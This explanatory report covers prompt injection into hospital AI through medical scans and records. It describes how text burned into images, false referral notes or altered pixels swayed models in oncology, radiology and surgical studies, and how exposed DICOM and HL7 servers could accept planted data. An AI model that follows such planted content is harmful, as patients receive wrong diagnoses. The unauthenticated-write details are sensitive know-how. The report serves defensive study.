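# Medical scans and patient records as routes for prompt injection into hospital AI

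## How scans and patient records reach a hospital's AI model

In a prompt injection, someone with no authority over an AI model manipulates what it does or concludes by placing content in its input. In a hospital, that input may be a CT scan, a referral note or a blood test result, and many people and machines contribute to it before it reaches a model.

Hospitals have used software to analyse scans for many years, but each of the older programs did one fixed task, such as drawing a box around a lesion or measuring its volume. A vision-language model is more general. It takes images and text together and answers in text. *Technical architecture for integrating vision-language models with DICOM viewers* (Albera, Colarieti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who highlights a mass in the liver and asks whether it looks more like a primary liver cancer or a metastasis, given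 the patient's history of melanoma. The answer depends on both the image and the mention of melanoma, so anyone who can change either may be able to change the answer.

Hospitals already use such models in live care. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied one that drafts X-ray reports in a 12-hospital academic health system. Radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 studies and spent about 15.5% less time on documentation, and peer reviewers found no drop in accuracy. A newer model turns three-dimensional chest CT volumes into narrative text, according to a company announcement in Imaging Technology News, *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also begun to give report-drafting software its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review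 but is not an approval. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported two for chest X-ray software in June, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November.

### DICOM files and the image archive

Medical scans are stored and sent using DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a common standard that is both a file format and a network protocol. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) dates DICOM to 1985, while *DICOMHawk* (Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 1993. Both dates are defensible, since the 1985 document was a forerunner with a different name.

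A typical DICOM file contains pixels, which make up the image, and a header. For a CT, the image is usually one slice from a stack. The header, or metadata, records who the patient is, which hospital and machine made the image, and what settings were used.

Text in a DICOM file can appear in the image as well as the header, for instance when a scanner stamps a patient's name or a label onto the picture. Radiologists call this burned-in text, and deleting the header does not remove it. A DICOM file also does not have to contain a picture. Elzer and colleagues point out that the format can wrap a PDF document, which lets a radiologist open laboratory results next to an X-ray.

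DICOM's network protocol lets two machines open a connection, establish how they will exchange data, and then store, search for or fetch files. The picture archiving and communication system (PACS) is at the centre of this traffic. It stores the hospital's scans and sends them to radiologists' screens and, increasingly, to AI software. Many PACS products include a web interface, image processing and diagnostic reports, and connect to the hospital's other record systems.

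### Orders, results and notes

Most of the text in a patient's record travels separately from the images. A hospital information system holds the central record, the radiology department has its own system for scheduling and reports, and the laboratory has another. Different companies built these systems with different technologies, so they need a shared format for messages.

The most common messaging standard is HL7 version 2, a text format from 1987. The organisation behind it reported in 2024 that 95% of US healthcare organisations and more than 35 countries were using it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial*. A message consists of lines called segments, and vertical bars divide each segment into fields. The tutorial's sample message reports a blood sodium test. The first segment identifies the sending laboratory and the type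 of message, the next ones give the patient's details and the doctor's order, and the last gives a sodium level of 142 mmol/L against a normal range of 135 to 145. Hospitals use similar messages to announce a patient's arrival, order a scan or deliver a written clinical report, so a field may hold a single number or some prose.

HL7 v2 is popular because it is easy to implement, and hospitals customise it heavily. Its message definitions don't specify how messages are sent or displayed. The communicating institutions agree on how to send them, and each institution decides how to display the ones it receives. A successor, version 3, never caught on, mainly because of its complexity.

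FHIR, which the same organisation introduced in 2011, has done better. It represents each part of a health system, such as a patient, a medication or an organisation, as a separate "resource", and the current release has 157 resource types. Programs read and write these resources over the web, the way ordinary websites exchange data. FHIR will probably be the easiest of the three standards for a new AI application to work with. A resource can also include a readable narrative and attached documents, so FHIR carries free text as well as coded values.

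### Security that nobody has to switch on

Part 15 of the DICOM standard covers encrypted connections, encrypted files, audit messages and digital signatures, which could let a recipient detect an altered scan. Part 7 describes how a user can prove their identity, for example with a password or a login token. The standard doesn't require anyone to use these features, so vendors choose which ones to build and hospitals choose which of those to turn on. DICOM's *Security* page states that DICOM "merely facilitates the use of encryption but does not mandate it".

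A buyer can at least find out which security profiles a product supports, because DICOM (2022) requires vendors to list them in a conformance statement, which sets out the parts of the standard a product implements. Local administrators are still responsible for policy, according to the introduction to the standard (DICOM, 2026).

HL7 v2 offers far less protection. Its only security feature is a segment for user credentials, added in version 2.6. The National Library of Medicine's sample messages use versions 2.5 and 2.5.1, which predate that segment. Whoever runs the network decides on all other protections, including encryption.

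HL7's *FHIR Security* page describes FHIR as "not a security protocol" and leaves implementers to protect their own systems. Its many recommendations include encrypting all real patient data in transit, authenticating every client and checking all input. FHIR also provides resources that record where data came from and who has accessed it, and it reserves places for digital signatures, but hospitals can use the standard without any of these. Brüggemann and colleagues nevertheless consider FHIR much easier to secure than its predecessor, because well-tested web defences apply to it. The same team's internet scans in October 2025 found 2,841 healthcare services with authentication flaws.

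Even a perfectly configured connection can carry false data. Encryption and authentication can confirm which machine is on the other end and stop outsiders from changing a message on the way, but they don't verify that its contents are true. If an authorised user, or a thief with that user's password, enters a false medical history, it will still arrive unchanged.

FHIR's advice is to check input and reject content "that would cause unwanted system behavior". This is demanding for a conventional program but reasonably well defined, since programmers know which characters and structures their software will treat as commands. The line is much harder to draw for a language model, because any sentence might affect the output.

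### Why a model can confuse data with instructions

The small X-ray model that Huang and colleagues studied illustrates the mechanism. Its image encoder turns patches of the radiograph into lists of numbers. Its text decoder receives those numbers along with a short clinical text containing the radiologist's name, the procedure, the reason for the examination, and a line about an earlier scan. The decoder uses both to write the report piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time.

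General-purpose models work on the same principle at a much larger scale. They process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and convert images into a form that can join the same sequence. The developer's standing instructions, the radiologist's question and the patient's history all enter that sequence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that nothing inside such a model separates data from instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label some passages as data and others as instructions, and train the model to prioritise the instructions. The NCSC regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

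Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form in the hope that the database will run them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf.

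IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definitions of two forms of prompt injection. The current edition of the institute's taxonomy is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the text that makes it misbehave. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker tampers with data that the model later reads while serving someone else. Hospitals have more reason to worry about the indirect form, in which a radiologist asks an honest question about a scan or record that an attacker has already tampered with.

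Here, "prompt injection" includes plain falsehoods as well as disguised commands, because an invented history of melanoma could push a model towards the wrong diagnosis without containing a command. Some writers use the term only for disguised commands. The drawback of the wider definition is that it puts two different failures under one name, and a defence that looks for suspicious instructions would miss a false but ordinary clinical sentence.

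An image can mislead a model even if it contains no words. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. The consequences of any of these attacks also depend on what the model can do. A model that only answers questions can give a wrong answer. An agent, meaning a model that can call software tools, could also be manipulated into taking a wrong action, such as searching an archive for further records or writing an entry into one.

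Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack changes the model's answer as intended:

attack success rate = cases in which the attack succeeds ÷ cases tested

Studies calculate an attack's success rate in different ways, and figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method. For example, if a model reads 100 scans, it might get 80 right. An attacker then tampers with all 100, and 40 of the 80 correct answers become wrong while the other 20 scans are still misread. Dividing the 40 new errors by all 100 scans gives a success rate of 40%. Dividing them by the 80 scans the model had read correctly gives 50%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 20 that were already wrong, gives 60%.

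### Two ways to connect a model to a viewer

The weaknesses an attacker could exploit depend largely on what the hospital's software passes to the model, and published designs differ on this. Albera and colleagues, at a hospital and university in Novara, Italy, built a viewer with a chat panel beside the scans. The radiologist selects a view, a sample of slices or a set of annotated images. The program records the exact settings behind each view, redraws it in the background, and places the result in the panel as a thumbnail. The radiologist then chooses which images to keep, types a question and sends everything together.

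The model receives the typed message and compressed JPEG or HEIC pictures, but not the DICOM header. Labels, measurements and other overlays can become part of the exported picture if the hospital allows it. The software does not automatically check for burned-in text and relies on configuration and hospital policy to keep identifying text out.

Its main strength is that a hospital could later reconstruct the model's input. The team captured ten views five times each, and all 50 images matched their counterparts pixel for pixel, but the test used only one laptop and one MRI series. It also checked only the path from viewer to model, so a faithful copy of a tampered scan would still pass.

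In London, Candito, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *OsiriXGPT*, wrote a plug-in for OsiriX, an existing DICOM viewer. The plug-in sends each request to OpenAI's cloud, where a November 2024 version of GPT-4o answers it. The request contains the radiologist's typed or dictated question, the conversation so far, and a JPEG if the question concerns an image. A standing instruction assigns the model the role of a radiology assistant and requires it to answer every prompt. Because the plug-in resends the earlier conversation every time, a misleading passage from the start would still be in the input several questions later.

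A local program that the team calls a gatekeeper strips the header and covers any writing it finds in the pixels before anything leaves the workstation. To test how well it catches writing, the researchers burned invented names and dates of birth into 210 MRI slices. The gatekeeper removed them from 189 (90%). Because the aim was privacy and the test text was personal details, this result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle other kinds of writing.

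Both designs keep the header from reaching the model but leave the pixels as a possible route. Both also let a radiologist control what the model receives. In the X-ray system that Huang and colleagues evaluated, a server instead collects the images and clinical text from the electronic record as soon as the examination ends, and a draft is ready within seconds, before any radiologist has seen the input.

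False text in a record or header is therefore a danger only for products that pass that text to the model. A hospital cannot work out its exposure from the DICOM standard alone and has to ask how each product assembles its input. A header that no model reads can still affect other software. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of CT methods, describes archives that use the description of an image series to decide how to arrange the series on the radiologist's screen.

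### One chest CT, from referral to draft report

A hypothetical 63-year-old patient has a scan for a persistent cough. The scan's route follows *Scheduled Workflow*, a specification from the initiative Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) for how HL7 and DICOM systems should work together in radiology.

The process begins at a registration desk, where a clerk types the patient's name, date of birth and address. The registration system adds an identification number, and an HL7 message carries these details to the other departments. HL7 is designed so that staff enter each piece of data only once, which prevents many typing errors. But if the first entry is wrong, every downstream system may copy the mistake, and nobody has a chance to notice it while retyping the data.

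The referring doctor, who may work outside the hospital, then orders the scan and writes the reason for it in their own words, perhaps "cough for eight weeks, former smoker, possible nodule on X-ray". Staff in the radiology department choose the procedure and a time, and their system adds an examination number. The system turns these entries into a worklist, the schedule that the scanner will use. This step translates text from HL7 into DICOM, and HL7's *FHIR Imaging ServiceRequest Profile IG* calls the translation well-defined.

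At the scanner, a technologist picks the patient from the worklist. The machine then copies the patient's identification into every image it creates, so the header of each slice contains what the clerk typed. *Using the IHE Scheduled Work Flow Integration Profile to Drive Modality Efficiency* (Moore, 2003) presents this convenience as a key part of the workflow. The scanner adds its settings and equipment details, and the technologist may add labels. The scanner's software computes the pixels from X-ray measurements and may burn text into some images.

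The files move to the hospital's image archive (PACS), which formally takes custody of them. Staff can still correct the patient's details there if someone mixed up two patients. The archive may also contain an older chest CT that the patient brought on a disc from another hospital. That scan's header and pixels came from people and machines the current hospital has never dealt with.

Other AI tools may process the scan before the drafting model does. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) opens with a chest CT for which one tool writes findings about a lung nodule into the PACS, a second posts a risk score to its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. Such tools can add AI-generated text and images to the patient's file, such as structured measurements, outlines of a nodule, or new pictures with the results drawn on them.

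The drafting model runs next. If it follows the design that Huang and colleagues described for X-rays, it receives the images, the doctor's reason for the scan, the name of the procedure and an earlier study for comparison. With a chat panel, the radiologist would enter a question and choose the image slices. An agent could also search the record for old notes, so whose words reach the model would depend on the search results. The model then writes a draft report, which may repeat or build on anything it received.

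Finally, a radiologist checks the draft, edits it and signs. In the study by Huang and colleagues, radiologists changed, added or deleted a median of about 31 words for every 100 the model generated for chest X-rays, so a good part of its wording usually survived. The signed report goes into the patient's record under the radiologist's name. Other doctors will base treatment on it, and when the patient returns for a follow-up scan, a model may receive it as part of the history.

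## The main views on the danger and its remedy

All sides of the debate over prompt injection in hospitals accept that planted content can change a medical AI model's conclusions. They disagree about how urgent the problem is and whether to fix it in the model or in the systems around it. The camps overlap, and several people discussed below have said things that support both sides.

### Dealing with injection before wide use

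Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues make the fullest case for urgency in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). They got all four general-purpose models they tested to overlook visible cancers, and concluded that the flaw needs fixing "before widespread clinical adoption".

Their argument that a flaw in how models take in input has no easy fix applies to all language models. The rest of their argument is specific to medicine. Models have probably seen less medical data than everyday material in training and are less accurate on it, and a wrong answer can kill a patient. Hospital staff are overworked, and hospitals have underfunded their security for years. Images often arrive from outside providers, and a hospital will probably send them out again to the company that runs the model, so attackers have an opening both when images arrive and when they leave. In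 these tests, the developers' built-in safeguards also did not work best where lives depend on them.

Clusmann and colleagues still encourage hospitals to adopt the models, because they expect them to reduce paperwork and help care follow guidelines more closely. They want the models hardened against prompt injection first, "ideally before approval as medical devices". That leaves little time, since hospitals already use report-drafting models and the FDA has put some on a faster track to approval.

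For radiology, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, similarly call for safeguards before anyone deploys such models where safety is at stake. They tested ten models on brain MRI and found that writing in the image, which the models read through optical character recognition (OCR), could override the evidence in the pixels even when human reviewers could not see the writing. None of the ten had been validated for clinical diagnosis, so the results are a better guide to what an unprotected model does than to how a finished hospital product would behave.

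In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about surgery and want the risk addressed before such models are used there. They tested four models on 100 short surgical videos. The most accurate model's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip. The study is a separate test, but its call for urgency comes partly from the same people, since two of its ten authors, Jan Clusmann and Jakob Nikolas Kather, also worked on the oncology paper.

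Some practising radiologists are worried too. Brendan S. Kelly, a fellow in AI and paediatric radiology at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, spoke about the security of AI systems at the European Congress of Radiology in Vienna in March 2026. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* quotes Kelly as saying that PDFs can contain injections but "DICOM headers are a particular vulnerability". AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* calls headers "a specific and unknown vulnerability". MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Do No Harm* (2026) links Kelly's warning to agents that process headers along with other documents.

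None of these three accounts mentions an experiment or incident involving headers. The warning is a reasonable inference from how language models work, but it applies only to products that pass the header to the model.

Kelly also takes a softer position on timing than the research teams. He urges caution but sets no condition that hospitals must meet first. According to MedicalExpo e-Magazine, he said radiologists cannot copy Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, because they have a duty to do no harm.

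### Putting ordinary hazards first

Kelly's talk also included a strong example for the other side. In March 2021, someone at Ireland's Health Service Executive clicked on a phishing email. About eight weeks later, ransomware locked systems across all 54 of the country's acute hospitals. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiology reports were written by hand in triplicate and junior radiologists were sent out to buy hard drives. Recovery took months. The attackers didn't need an AI model, and Kelly called a mistaken click "by far the most common route" into a system.

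The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published a joint white paper on protecting radiology data and devices in 2025. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) covers what four of the white paper's authors said at SIIM's 2026 meeting. They were mainly concerned about ransomware, phishing and how a department recovers after losing its network, and AI came up as an additional threat. Reza Forghani, one of the four, said that AI's conveniences and shortcuts also increase the risk.

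Figures for healthcare overall support these priorities. Healthcare in Europe cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025, the most of any critical sector. In the EU, ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of the 2024 incidents that disrupted patient care. The evidence on radiology is weaker. Po-Hao Chen, the white paper's lead author, said that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments. He also said that such attacks have grown exponentially since 2000, but the basis for that claim is unclear if there are no published data.

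Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, a neuroradiologist at University Hospital Basel, belongs partly to each camp. She led a 2025 special report on language-model security in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to RSNA's *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology*, she and her co-authors say hospitals must carefully assess the risks before deployment, which is close to the urgent view. But she thinks patients should be aware of the risks without worrying too much, because awareness, regulation and investment in security are increasing. Much of her advice is standard security practice: strong passwords, multi-factor authentication, software updates, regular training and avoiding tools the IT department has not approved.

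She warned radiologists more sharply at the Vienna congress in 2026. Hall (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risks with Large Language Models*, quotes her as saying that language models make cyberattacks "far easier, especially for non-experts". This is compatible with her 2025 statement, which she made to reassure patients when hospitals had only begun to adopt these models. She had already said in 2025 that the vulnerability might grow as hospitals connected models to their systems.

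Other researchers point out that records can mislead a model without any attacker. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, give the example of a diagnostic error that clinicians copy from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. AI can also introduce errors. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding AI-written notes to older hospital records changed the summaries that other models later wrote. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into those summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. The added notes were synthetic, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does in real hospitals.

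The wording of a question can mislead a model even when the person asking means no harm. In RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, the researcher Dietrich suggests that models learn in training to treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness. Biased wording had its greatest effect on questions that combined text with images.

None of these researchers says that injection can wait. Linzmayer and Elhadad list copied errors alongside deliberate attacks without ranking them higher. The strongest argument for dealing with ordinary hazards first, which nobody named here makes outright, is that a hospital has a limited security budget, and phishing, ransomware and copied errors are already causing harm. Money spent on these problems would also help against injection, because an attacker who cannot get into the network has fewer ways to tamper with a scan, and a cleaner record contains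 less that could mislead a model.

This argument has a weakness, which is that injection could do a different kind of damage. Staff notice ransomware quickly because their systems stop working, whereas a false sentence in a record may look like any other. An attacker can also choose the patient and the error, while a copied mistake arises by accident. Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno who also spoke in Vienna, described how a future extortionist might corrupt a small share of a hospital's files and then demand payment for a list of the uncorrupted ones. Preparing only for locked systems would not help a hospital tell which scans had been altered.

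### Making the model harder to mislead

Clusmann and colleagues see promise in better alignment training, in which developers teach a model how they want it to behave. They would train it to put the ethical answer ahead of blindly obeying an improper request. Their evidence is suggestive but thin, because telling the models to behave ethically made a significant difference for only one of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They credit its developer's alignment research for that result. Companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check this explanation, and Clusmann and colleagues ask them to publish more.

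Prompting models to reason more carefully is a possible remedy, but it had mixed results in the surgical study. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of any bleeding before giving a verdict. Under attack, this raised one model's accuracy from 42% to 67% and lowered another's from 50% to 37%. The test used only ten clips, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that one model improved and the other got worse. The false text had also distorted the intermediate assessments, so a model could reason carefully from something it had misperceived.

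In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) offer a more developed proposal, which needs no retraining. They argue that looking for text that gives the model orders, as many existing defences do, is the wrong approach in medicine, because an attacker can write something that looks like an ordinary clinical opinion. In one of their tests, a false note attributed to a team of specialists still succeeded in 31% to 44% of cases against the best existing defence.

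Their alternative relies on an inconsistency in how models treat planted passages. After a model had followed one, they showed it the same passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases, so it had the knowledge to spot the problem but did not use it when making the decision.

After the system reaches a decision, the defence uses a model to sort the record into observations, such as symptoms and test results, and interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any interpretation favours the decision, another step checks each one against the observations, without seeing what the system decided. The software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system decides again. On questions from a medical licensing exam, the defence cut the attack success rate from 22–61%, depending on the system, to 4–7%.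 Accuracy without an attack barely changed, and the defence remained effective against attackers who knew about it.

The best argument for using the model's own medical knowledge as protection is probably that it also covers falsehoods that contain no command. It could catch honest mistakes too, since the check does not depend on who wrote a sentence or why. But it needs reliable observations to check against. If someone has falsified the blood test or the scan itself, a wrong diagnosis may look well supported.

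### Distrusting whatever comes in

Others prefer to assume that someone will eventually fool the model. Akbasli and colleagues found that warnings in the prompt helped only partly, and they want hospitals to treat any writing in an image as untrusted. They would surround the model with software that handles such writing separately, records of where each image came from, and compulsory human checks. Kelly proposes that an agent's permissions should fall when it reads something from a less trusted source. The NCSC's description of language models as inherently confusable supports this view, because it implies that no amount of training will make them dependable gatekeepers.

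Limiting an agent's permissions is appealing because it does not require predicting every trick. An agent that cannot write to the archive cannot corrupt it, whatever text an attacker plants. But these limits do much less for a model that only drafts reports, because the danger is an incorrect report, which the model can produce without any special permission.

"System-level" security can also mean measures that do little against false content. The special report's example, as RSNA presents it, is an open-source model in a hospital's private cloud, with a firewall, continuous monitoring and encryption that allows computation on data without revealing it. This setup would make it harder to steal records or tamper with the model, but the model would still read a false referral note that arrived through a legitimate channel.

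Safeguards also have drawbacks. Cuocolo warned in Vienna that measures such as watermarking add expense and delay, which matters in emergencies. Removing all writing from images would also lose information. According to analytica-world's *What are the risks of large language or base models*, when Kather's group added handwritten labels to pathology images, the models performed almost perfectly as long as the labels were true. Sakib and colleagues delete only unsupported judgements, because another clinician's sound diagnosis should inform the decision.

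Few people insist on a single remedy. Clusmann and colleagues, for example, want better-aligned models, stronger infrastructure and human review of critical decisions. In practice, people disagree about which safeguard a hospital should rely on when another fails.

### The questions that divide them

Five questions account for most of the disagreement.

1. Can outsiders place content in these systems? The experiments mostly assume that they can. Sakib and colleagues say explicitly that they do not study how the text gets into a record. If it is difficult, injection is a problem for a few well-resourced attackers, and the case for ordinary hazards first becomes much stronger.

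2. Does the content sway the model? It did in every study described here, but the researchers tested general-purpose or research models, often with exam questions or a small set of selected images. A hospital product may filter its input or show the model less of it.

3. Who would bother? Clusmann and colleagues list cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors. Akinci D'Antonoli's point that attacks now take less skill widens the field, but it does not supply a motive, and criminals already make money from ransomware.

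4. Would anyone notice? Nearly everyone wants a human to check the output, which helps only if the person can see that something is wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that models often left the misleading sentence out of their visible answers, even when they had mentioned it in their reasoning. AuntMinnieEurope adds the worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skill to catch its errors.

5. Which defences hold? Supporters of model-level fixes need them to work on real records and against forged findings as well as forged opinions. Supporters of system-level fixes have to show that a hospital can distrust its incoming data and still get useful answers quickly enough to treat patients.

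## Whether outsiders can reach and alter imaging systems

To plant false content in a scan, an attacker needs write access, the ability to add or change data in a system. Most public research on imaging security is about theft, which requires only read access, the ability to view data. An outsider who has one kind of access often has the other, because a server that doesn't check who is connecting may let a stranger do anything. However, some hospital systems reveal almost nothing to outsiders but would probably accept new data from them.

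### Services that answer strangers

Brüggemann and colleagues carried out the broadest survey of medical systems on the open internet. In October 2025 they tried the roughly 3.7 billion usable addresses in IPv4, the older addressing system, and up to 139 million in IPv6, which is too large to search completely. They found 9,141 DICOM services, 917 HL7 v2 services and 1,477 FHIR services. About a quarter of the machines were in the United States, with Brazil and India next. They counted 2,841 services with authentication flaws, but that total combines three quite different situations.

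The evidence that DICOM services expose patient records is fairly direct. Brüggemann and colleagues connected under a generic name, without a password, and 1,903 services accepted the connection and supported searches. The researchers then requested a single patient record from each and checked only the status code, which showed that 1,780 had complied. Most of the failed connections occurred because the researchers had not addressed the service by the name its operator had given it. Some operators rely on this name as a kind of password, but it is meant to identify equipment, and the researchers don't consider it adequate authentication.

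For HL7, the researchers sent a query about a patient called Mr Spock, who was unlikely to be in any hospital's records. Only 30 services clearly processed it, and 677 could not, mostly because they don't support searches. The researchers counted 903 services as having authentication flaws, which was every service except 14 whose replies hinted at some check on the sender or recipient. That count is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could steal records. It is more relevant to tampering, because HL7 v2 mainly pushes new data into other systems, and the researchers assume that an outsider could change data on almost all of these services. They did not test this, since a successful attempt might have altered a real patient's record. More than half of the machines with an HL7 service also had a DICOM one, a combination typical of image archives.

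For FHIR, the team queried each service for its number of patients, without requesting any records. They report that 242 services returned counts, totaling 2,124,518 patients. Three services account for about 80% of these. Some entries may be duplicates or test data. The team assumes that a server that returns the count would also return the records, which is likely but not certain.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. The 242 leaking FHIR services are reported as part of a group of 225, and the totals for the three protocols add up to 2,925, 84 more than the published total. The differences are too small to change the overall conclusion, but the counts are best treated as approximate.

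Of the three standards, only FHIR was designed for use across the internet, and professional operators can evidently secure it. Brüggemann and colleagues also examined 51,443 FHIR services from a public list that draws on US health software developers. They could have retrieved patient data from only one, which held data on a single patient.

Of the exposed systems, 94.4% did not support encryption. About a third of FHIR machines did, compared with 4.6% of DICOM machines and only two of the HL7 services. Without encryption, someone positioned between two machines can read their traffic and may be able to change it, as Dameff and colleagues demonstrated for HL7 in 2018. Brüggemann and colleagues argue that a hospital might reasonably leave its internal traffic unencrypted, because an expired encryption certificate can cut off communication between medical devices. That reasoning doesn't apply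 to systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

1,373 systems were running software with at least one known security flaw. Of these, 1,333 were DICOM systems and 40 were FHIR systems. The count includes no HL7 systems because HL7 replies don't show which software sent them. The team checked the version numbers that servers reported against a public database of flaws. They did not try to exploit the flaws, so some systems may have had other protections.

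### How many of these systems belong to hospitals

The survey probably missed some real services. Brüggemann and colleagues scanned from a single location in Germany, tried only the most common settings for each protocol and skipped networks whose operators had opted out. Many FHIR services also use web addresses that a scanner cannot guess. For these reasons the team calls its results a lower bound on the number of healthcare services online.

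But the counts aren't a lower bound on the number of hospitals, because the researchers did not look at patient data and so could not distinguish working archives from test systems or honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to watch attackers. When the team notified the operators of 5,806 machines, only 26 people returned its questionnaire, and 13 of them volunteered that their system was a honeypot. People who run decoys may be unusually willing to answer such emails, so these replies can't be used to estimate the share of honeypots among all the machines, but they do show that the count included some.

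In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues found 6,646 machines that appeared to support DICOM and discarded 2,625 of them (39%) as decoys or noise (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). About 1,100 machines, for example, appeared to offer DICOM on all five of the network ports the team tried, which real installations don't do. Another 1,194 left out identifying details that the standard requires. The researchers concede that real systems may also omit these details, so the filter could have removed some real systems.

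Of the 4,021 remaining machines, 3,979 accepted a connection without a password and answered a harmless test message. Yaben and colleagues stopped there for ethical reasons, so their figure does not show how many of the machines would give out records. It is most comparable to the 4,500 DICOM services that answered the same kind of message in the earlier survey, not the 1,780 that carried out a search.

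Nobody has applied the filter to those 1,780. The proportion of decoys among them could well be higher than 39%, because a decoy has to answer searches to keep an attacker's interest. The software counts are another hint of this. Brüggemann and colleagues found 337 services that identified themselves as using the image library of the OsiriX viewer. While notifying operators, Yaben and colleagues learned of 147 honeypots that imitated OsiriX.

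Yaben and colleagues also tried to identify the machines' owners. They could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, although the ownership records they used are incomplete. By May 2026, only one of the five hospitals was still reachable, and it was running badly outdated software. An older study gives a similar impression. According to Brüggemann and colleagues, Klick and colleagues first identified German hospitals and then looked for the services they exposed, and their results showed no DICOM, HL7 or FHIR.

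In 2023 Sina Yazdanmehr presented a scan that found 3,806 open DICOM servers and, unlike the newer scans, retrieved patient records. Later papers attribute different totals to this work: 16 million personal records in one, 43.5 million patient records in another and 59 million in a third. The two smaller numbers add up to roughly the largest, so they may count different kinds of record. Any of these totals would mean that strangers can reach real archives, not just test data. It is unknown how many of these archives belong to hospitals, or how many of those hospitals pass scans to an AI model.

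Warning the operators has done little so far. Four weeks after Brüggemann and colleagues sent their notices, the number of exposed machines had fallen by 1.6% for DICOM, 3.7% for HL7 and 15% for FHIR. They had first approached a national computer emergency response team, which replied that it was not responsible. Most vendors responded to Yaben and colleagues with resistance or scepticism, and one categorised their report as spam.

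### From reading a scan to changing one

None of these surveys tested write access on a live system, which would have been unethical. The best evidence comes from a laboratory test in which Yaben and colleagues installed four image archives and two viewers from five vendors on their own machine, turned off its firewall and connected as an outsider would. No product required a password for DICOM connections. In every basic installation, a client that connected could perform the full range of DICOM operations, including storing new files. Only one product checked the names and network addresses of connecting clients by default.

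Many of the 3,979 exposed machines would therefore probably accept a false scan, although their operators may have changed the defaults. Some products have other protections. For example, the web portals of one certified archive consistently rejected the team's requests, although the DICOM service behind them still responded.

The laboratory result matters at least as much inside a hospital's network, which internet surveys don't cover. The attackers who disrupted Ireland's hospitals in 2021 got in through a phishing email, and a similar intruder would connect to the archive from a machine on the hospital's own network. If the archive still has its default settings, nothing in the DICOM connection itself would stop the intruder from writing to it.

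An interface meant for reading can allow more than reading. Brüggemann and colleagues note that Yazdanmehr's 2023 work included an SQL injection flaw exploitable through an archive's search function. A hospital that gives a program permission only to search therefore relies on the archive's software to enforce that limit.

In 2019, Markel Picado Ortiz showed that one file can be both a valid DICOM image and an executable program. An attacker with write access might use this to hide malware in a scan that still opens normally in ordinary viewers, though a person or another program would have to run it. This threatens the hospital's computers rather than the diagnosis.

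The other demonstration, by Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues, is closer to prompt injection. They used deep learning to alter CT scans, adding signs of lung cancer to some and removing them from others. The changes were in the pixels and contained no text or commands, so a hospital could not detect them by checking the header text. An AI model that read such a scan correctly would still give the wrong answer, because the scan itself would be false. According to Brüggemann and colleagues, Mirsky's team concluded that encryption and digital signatures, both optional in DICOM, are the best protection.

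### What recent software flaws allow

A password-protected archive can still have software flaws. Security notices often give similar severity scores to flaws that let an attacker crash a system, read from it, run code on it or change what it stores, but the risk of false content depends heavily on which of these a flaw allows.

Crashes are the least relevant kind of failure here because they don't put false information into a scan, though they can delay care. *Santesoft Sante PACS Server*, an August 2025 notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes a flaw that could let someone without a password send a malformed message and stop the archive until somebody restarted it by hand. Paubox covers a flaw in Grassroots DICOM, a shared open-source library, that can crash the applications built on it.

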